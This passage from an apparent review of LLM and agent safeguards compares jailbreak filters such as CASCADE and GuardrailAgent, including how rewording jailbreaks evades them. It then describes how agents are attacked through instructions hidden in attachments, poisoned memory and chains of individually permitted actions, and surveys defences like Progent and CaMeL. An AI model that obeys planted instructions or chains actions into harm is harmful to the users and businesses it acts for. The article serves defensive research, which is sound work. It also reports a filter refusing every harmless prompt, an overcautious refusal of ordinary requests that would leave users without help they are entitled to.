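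The choice of version or settings can matter as much as the choice of filter. In a separate test by Mia and colleagues, Prompt Guard refused all 250 of the same harmless prompts. No attacks succeeded against it, but its usefulness score was zero. All three CASCADE combinations included Prompt Guard but refused only 1.2% to 8.0% of the harmless prompts. Mia and colleagues may have used Meta's first version, which often labelled ordinary text as an injection.

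CASCADE was not an adaptive test. Luo and Han picked the five attacks because they worked well on models without added defences, and acknowledged that this choice could miss attacks aimed at a particular filter. They also left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because published attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs. The UK institute's experts broke every system they tested, so a near-zero success rate for published attacks is poor evidence that a model is secure.

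*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that updates itself. The filter protects chatbots, not agents, despite its name. One language model compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. A second model compares the reply with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. When the second check catches an attack that the first missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection of known jailbreaks.

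The input check started with an empty collection and learned to detect 80% of attacks after about 90 examples. The full system detected 93.9% on ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. It did worst on PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more in wording. On GPT-3.5 it caught 70% of PAIR's prompts and 91% of TAP's.

The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One of these was a request for a day's itinerary in Rome, which resembled an adventure holiday planning prompt in a public collection of jailbreaks. Filters that gather their examples automatically also pick up labelling mistakes like this one.

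It is also slow. A harmless message normally goes through both checks, which together take about ten seconds and cost about $0.009, or $9,000 per million messages. If 100 of every million messages were attacks, it would raise about 94 correct alarms and 16,000 false ones for that $9,000.

Chang and colleagues ran two adaptive tests, but both were limited. In the first, they added instructions meant to confuse the input check, and its detection rate fell from 93.1% to 85.9% at worst. In the second, they reworded each of 1,440 jailbreaks until it no longer resembled the stored examples or had gone through 20 rounds of changes. Of the reworded prompts, 48 got past the whole input check, and 20 produced a harmful answer.

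The second result overstates the defence's strength. The search targeted only the comparison with stored prompts and stopped once it got past that, without going on to the other input check or the output check. A stronger test would have used the final outcome as feedback, as Nasr and colleagues did with the twelve defences in 2025.

### When the model can act

CASCADE and GuardrailAgent inspect a user's message and the model's reply, but an agent can take many steps between the two. An agent asked to pay this week's invoices might make a plan, open the mailbox, read the attachments, look up notes from earlier tasks and send instructions to the payment software before reporting that it has finished.

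A hostile instruction in an attachment reaches the model after the firewall has approved the user's request. The agent's final report may also look harmless, and an output filter reads it only after the agent has made a payment. Mia and colleagues point out that checking the final answer cannot reverse a payment or remove false information that the agent has stored.

Stored information is especially difficult to handle because an agent may save a false note during one conversation and act on it days later in another, where the messages contain nothing suspicious. In a system with several agents, one agent can also pass hostile text to the others.

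Harm may also come from the order of the actions. An agent may have permission to read a customer list, save a copy of a file and share a folder. Each action is ordinary office work, but together they can make the list public. A filter that judges each action separately could approve all three.

Mia and colleagues found that checking only an agent's final answer can miss an attack on its planning. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writing the answers and a smaller model choosing the tools. Without an attack, the agent made an unsafe plan on 26.0% of tasks and gave a forbidden final answer on 13.5%. The attack raised the share of unsafe plans to 91.5%, while forbidden answers fell slightly to 11.5%.

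Adding a defence called Self-Eval reduced forbidden answers to zero, but 93.6% of plans were still unsafe. It also increased the average task time from 122 to 503 seconds. In another experiment, the researchers planted harmful entries in the agent's memory, and the agent retrieved them every time, whichever defence they used. Self-Eval again prevented all the forbidden answers but left the harmful entries in memory.

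These results are from one small model. The percentages for final answers are consistent with a total of 52 tasks, which would make the fall from 13.5% to 11.5% a difference of one task. The measures of tool use are even less informative, since the judge rated 94% of the agent's search queries unsafe before any attack, probably because the tasks themselves were harmful. An unsafe plan does less damage than an unsafe payment, and the experiment does not show how many of the plans would have caused real harm.

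Several newer defences check what an agent does instead of what it writes. Progent, which Mia and colleagues include in their review, gives the agent a list of the tools it may use and the values it may enter. Ordinary software checks every call against the list, so persuasive wording in an attachment doesn't affect the check. CaMeL works out the steps from the user's request and prevents text from other sources from changing them. For example, an invoice could supply an amount but not add a second payment.

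CaMeL assumes that the user is honest, so it does not address jailbreaks that users write themselves. It can also allow steps that its rules permit individually but that are harmful in combination. AgentSpec, which lets developers write rules for particular moments in a task, has a similar weakness because it checks one step at a time and does not predict where a series of steps will lead.

AttriGuard replays part of an agent's task under different conditions to test whether the user's request or outside text caused a proposed action. MELON, which uses a similar idea, failed against adaptive attacks in the 2025 retest. AttriGuard's tests are different and may be harder to fool, but MELON's failure is a good reason to wait for an adaptive test before judging it.

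Fixed permissions limit the damage even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. But someone has to write the rules for every tool, and the permissions are only as good as those rules. For example, a rule that allows payments only to approved suppliers won't stop the agent from paying an approved supplier for an invoice the supplier never sent.
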